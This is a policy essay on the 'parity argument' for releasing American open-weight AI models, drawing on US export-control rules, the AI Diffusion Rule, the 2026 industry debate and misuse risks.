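A company may be able to show that its model is no better than Qwen or Kimi and would save Chinese labs no time. To conclude that it should be free to publish the weights, the company must also assume that a release is acceptable if it adds nothing for China. US export law has long had a rule like this for machines and other goods.

### Foreign availability

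If Chinese buyers can already get an equally good machine elsewhere, a US control on exporting it costs American manufacturers sales and protects nobody. An American company can therefore ask the Commerce Department to lift a control on the grounds of foreign availability. The test appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, from the department's export-control office. For exports to China, it has four conditions:

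- China makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
- The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- The supply is large enough to make the US control ineffective, which for China means enough to meet its military needs.
- The foreign item is of comparable quality. It has to be alike in function, technological approach, performance and service life, and in anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.

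If all four hold, Commerce lifts the control unless the president overrides the finding on national security grounds. An override lasts six months, or up to eighteen with an extension, and the government has to use that time to negotiate an end to the foreign supply. If the talks fail, Commerce lifts the control anyway.

Commerce has decided one such case, on plasma etching equipment, which carves tiny patterns into silicon during chipmaking. In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association for the chip industry's suppliers, told Commerce that China already made machines as good as the controlled American ones. Officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a chip factory that used one of the Chinese machines. The following February, Commerce agreed with SEMI in a notice in the Federal Register (2015) and proposed that allied countries drop their matching control. In May, a rule in the Federal Register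 (2015) made the equipment eligible for a licence exception.

Commerce could still control later machines, and in December 2024 it put new controls on certain etching tools that can help make advanced AI chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

In August 2025 gpt-oss would have easily met three of the four conditions. Qwen3 and R1 were on Hugging Face, Chinese companies had made them, and a lab can make as many copies as it wants from a single download. The fourth condition, comparable quality, is harder to meet. The Chinese models were about as good as gpt-oss overall, but DeepSeek's were worse at hacking, and it is unclear whether any Chinese model that ran on one chip was as good. The regulation also calls for companies to report how far the foreign item relies on US technology, which would make the accusations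 about distillation relevant.

If Commerce decides it was wrong to lift the control on an etching machine, it can restore the control and stop further sales. A company can't take back weights it has released, so it ought to want stronger evidence of a Chinese match than Commerce needed in 2015.

Foreign availability is a reason for the government to stop forbidding something it can't prevent. It is a weaker reason for a company to release a model, because the release can harm someone else even when a control would be useless against China.

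### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government first set out a general policy on open weights in the NTIA report of July 2024. The report recommended that the government encourage audits and transparency, and require them where it had the authority. It also suggested looking ahead by watching closed models, since their abilities were good indicators of what open-weight models might do later.

Six months later, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first general US export control on model weights. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Commerce reasoned that closed models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign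 sources, so controlling them would achieve nothing.

The threshold was high for its time. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. If each chip managed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable guess for this kind of work, the total was:

2,100,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so OpenAI could have exported gpt-oss without a licence even if it had kept the model closed.

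The rule exempted open-weight models. Commerce knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also thought that the benefits of open-weight models to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks "for now". That judgement didn't depend on what models Chinese labs had.

The parity argument did appear in another exemption, for closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that people with harmful plans would have no reason to steal the weights of a weaker closed model when they could download a stronger open one. The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Energy Department would determine which closed models qualified.

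This exemption meant that the threshold would rise as open models improved. If a Chinese lab had published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, American companies could have exported, without a licence, the weights of any closed model trained with fewer operations. A later, better Chinese release would have loosened the control further.

Commerce planned to measure capability by combining widely used benchmarks. An average can hide a large lead in one skill, so the exemption could have covered a closed model that was much better at hacking than any open one.

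On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for burdening American companies and damaging relations with dozens of countries, but not for its treatment of open weights.

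The rule remained in force for at least a year after this announcement. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the formal steps to repeal it. An investment newsletter reported the formal repeal on 2 December (Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

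The repeal seems to be part of a chip rule that took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that rule restores earlier licence requirements for advanced chips and exempts US-headquartered firms in five countries. Gayed also mentions the exemption. If Commerce repealed the whole Diffusion Rule, it removed the moving threshold as well as the control on closed weights.

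### When small steps add up

A purely relative rule compares each new model with the best one already available. Suppose the best available model scores 60, the rule allows increases of up to 2 points, and ten companies in turn each release a model 2 points better than the last. The rule would allow all ten releases, and the tenth model would score 80. If models became dangerous at 75, the rule would still allow the eighth, which scores 76, because it is only 2 points better than the seventh.

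The foreign-availability regulation addresses a similar problem with quantities. A company that Commerce has refused a licence can cite foreign availability to seek approval for that one sale, but the regulation includes a warning against a series of such sales that together supply enough to make the control ineffective. It has no similar safeguard against a series of small improvements in quality.

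OpenAI researchers and the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 both warned about this build-up. OpenAI's two-question test partly addressed it, because the High level doesn't change when a competitor publishes something.

Defenders of a relative rule can reply that a step adds nothing lasting if someone else would have taken it anyway. Whether they are right depends on how fast the rival would have improved on its own. Suppose the ten releases come a month apart, starting today, and the rival also starts at 60. The table shows how much further along the rival would be at the tenth release, nine months from now, than it would have been without the releases.

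| Rival's own pace | Its level in nine months without the releases | What the releases add by then | How long the rival would need to gain that alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a month | 78 | 2 points | 1 month |
| 1 point a month | 69 | 11 points | 11 months |
| Half a point a month | 64.5 | 15.5 points | 31 months |

All ten companies would report an increase of 2 points, whichever row was true. If the rival improves by 2 points a month, the reply is correct, and ten releases give the rival no more of a head start than one. If it improves by 1 point a month, the releases put it almost a year ahead. A company can't tell which case it is in by comparing its model with the best one available, because that model may be partly a result of the earlier releases.

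The argument also depends on who the "someone else" is. If other American companies would have taken the step, one company's restraint achieves little, but Congress could restrain all of them at once. In that case, the argument can be a good defence for one developer but a poor basis for national policy. If Chinese labs would have taken the step, neither the company nor Congress can do much about it.

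The objection that small gains add up is weaker against American releases that were behind China's on every ability that matters, because releases that each add nothing also add nothing together. Most American open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 were behind the Chinese ones overall, so any accumulated gain has probably come from narrower abilities where American models were ahead, or from Chinese labs outdoing one another.

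A regulator could deal with accumulation by fixing the baseline for a year. In the example, it might set the baseline at 60 and allow a total increase of 6 points, which the third release would use up. The fourth company would then have to wait because of its three competitors' releases, even if a Chinese lab had meanwhile published a model at 70. An absolute limit on dangerous abilities avoids making a company wait because of its competitors, though it may also stop the company from publishing something that people can already get from China.

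### Whether a release makes Chinese labs publish sooner

The formulas for time gained treat Chinese release dates as fixed, but an American release could change them. Suppose a Chinese lab has finished a model that scores 70 and plans to publish it in June. In April, an American company publishes one that scores 65. The Chinese lab doesn't want to lose developers to the American model, so it publishes its own in April too. Small Chinese firms then get the better model two months early because of the American release, even though the American model itself doesn't help anyone who can use the Chinese one.

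A lab that hurries a release gains no capability by doing so. It gives its Chinese competitors an earlier look at its work, and it may skip some safety testing. A lab could also withhold a model because it decides the model is no longer impressive enough to publish.

I can't easily find a clear case of an American release prompting a Chinese one. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days after Meta published Muse Spark Open. Moonshot can't have trained the model in response, though it could have moved the announcement. But it was also competing with Z.ai and DeepSeek for the same developers, and Chinese flagships were already coming out every few months. I put more weight on rivalry among Chinese labs than on anything Meta did.

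Competition has had a more visible effect in the United States. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Kimi K3's debut in July 2026 set off an industry campaign to defend open weights.

### What the positions of 2026 rest on

The campaign's main document was Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but added their names that weekend, according to Axios, while Anthropic still did not sign.

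The letter argues that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training it themselves or paying frontier prices. It also argues that open weights create competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and free customers from depending on one supplier. The signatories admit that nobody can recall released weights or easily trace modified copies, but they answer that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that would stay hidden in a closed one.

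None of these reasons depends on how good Chinese models are. If an American release saved Chinese labs three months, the benefits would be the same, but someone would have to weigh them against that help. The signatories don't do this. They come closest when they warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Many of them also have a commercial interest, since Meta and Reflection publish open models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

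Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greater worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether Chinese labs publish their weights, and he wants tighter controls on chips and action on distillation to address it. He worries less, but still worries, that someone will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. He wants mandatory safety tests to address that risk in every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, Chinese or American.

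Amodei doesn't rely on the parity argument either. His tests would measure what a model can do, regardless of what people can already download. He doesn't discuss what an American open release gives Chinese labs, but his reasons for withholding chips seem to count against publishing an American frontier model, because that would give those labs the result of training they lack the chips to do. Those reasons would be much weaker against a model like gpt-oss. Axios reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was ever his aim.

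Think tanks have mostly based their arguments on American influence and competition. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Washington research centre CSIS, Lauryn Williams (2026) argues that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* treats open models as a source of soft power and recommends stronger American support for them.

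The most detailed proposal is the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026. The leading American labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The institute proposes granting this protection to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because they can't plan around American releases, which are voluntary one-offs. It also wants competition to lower prices, and objects that the companies making Chinese models are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules.

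This plan doesn't depend on the parity argument, but the argument could help set the schedule. If the lag is seven months and adoption takes two, the earlier formula implies that releasing a model saves China no time once the model is five months old. A lab could publish its flagship at that age and still offer developers something useful. It would need to revise the schedule regularly, because the lag differs between abilities and changes with each Chinese release.

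The argument that open releases win influence abroad conflicts with the parity argument. A foreign developer has most reason to choose an American open model when it is better than the Chinese ones, which is also when it would help Chinese labs most. A model that is safe to publish because Kimi is better will win fewer users from Kimi. The conflict is only partial, since people also choose models for their size, price or origin. But advocates can't easily promise that the same release will both attract developers worldwide and give Chinese labs no help.

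Some writers rely on something like the parity argument. A 2026 article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably couldn't slow China, because innovation already spreads through releases and developers on every continent. The Hudson Institute opposes rules that "fence in American models while Chinese alternatives spread", but accepts targeted controls on frontier capability. The parity argument supports roughly the same position, since it gives no reason to release models with capabilities that China hasn't matched.

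### Misuse by everyone else

A developer can't publish weights for hospitals and universities while keeping them from China or from criminals. As Just Security pointed out in its earlier article on export controls, checking who receives a model would end the open access that makes it useful. The developer therefore makes one decision for everyone, and a finding about Chinese labs can inform only part of it.

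Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 70 at some dangerous task but needs eighteen chips, and the best model that runs on one chip scores 50. An American company publishes a one-chip model that scores 60. DeepSeek gains nothing, but a criminal group with a single chip gains 10 points, and there may be many such groups. The company could then be right that it had not accelerated China at all and still have made attacks easier.

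The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* applies the parity argument to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It says foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does to its own developers. It adds that someone who wants such a weapon would also need practical expertise, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and that getting the text is not the main obstacle.

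Amodei is more worried about biology. He thinks a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to produce. The disagreement is largely about whether knowledge or physical access is harder to obtain. If physical access is harder, as the Wilson Center argues, even a model well ahead of China's might add little danger. If knowledge is harder, a small improvement in a model's ability to guide laboratory work could matter a great deal.

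The availability of foreign models is a good argument for release only for abilities those models have. In August 2025, for example, gpt-oss gave better help with errors in unpublished laboratory procedures than Kimi K2 or Qwen3 did. The argument is stronger for abilities that Chinese models do have. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models' safeguards were far easier to bypass with prompts than those of American models, so a criminal may already find the Chinese models more convenient.

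Safeguards make little lasting difference once the weights are public, since people can sometimes remove them within minutes, according to Tech Policy Press. It argues that open models still need as much supervision as closed ones, although critics conclude that government safety reviews of open models would be pointless. A review could still be useful if the testers first removed the safeguards and then measured what the model could do without them, as OpenAI did with specially trained copies of gpt-oss.

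The US government had not required this by the summer of 2026. An executive order of 3 June called for a framework for testing advanced models before release. Two months later, officials showed AI companies a voluntary version that exempted open-weight models, but they were still considering whether to include them, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

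The earlier Just Security article proposed assessing each model separately, with independent oversight. Developers would publish low-risk models freely and give the riskiest ones, such as a model that could help design a biological weapon, only to vetted researchers. Under such a system, evidence that Chinese open models match an American model would count in favour of releasing it, but that evidence couldn't replace tests of what the model would let other people do.
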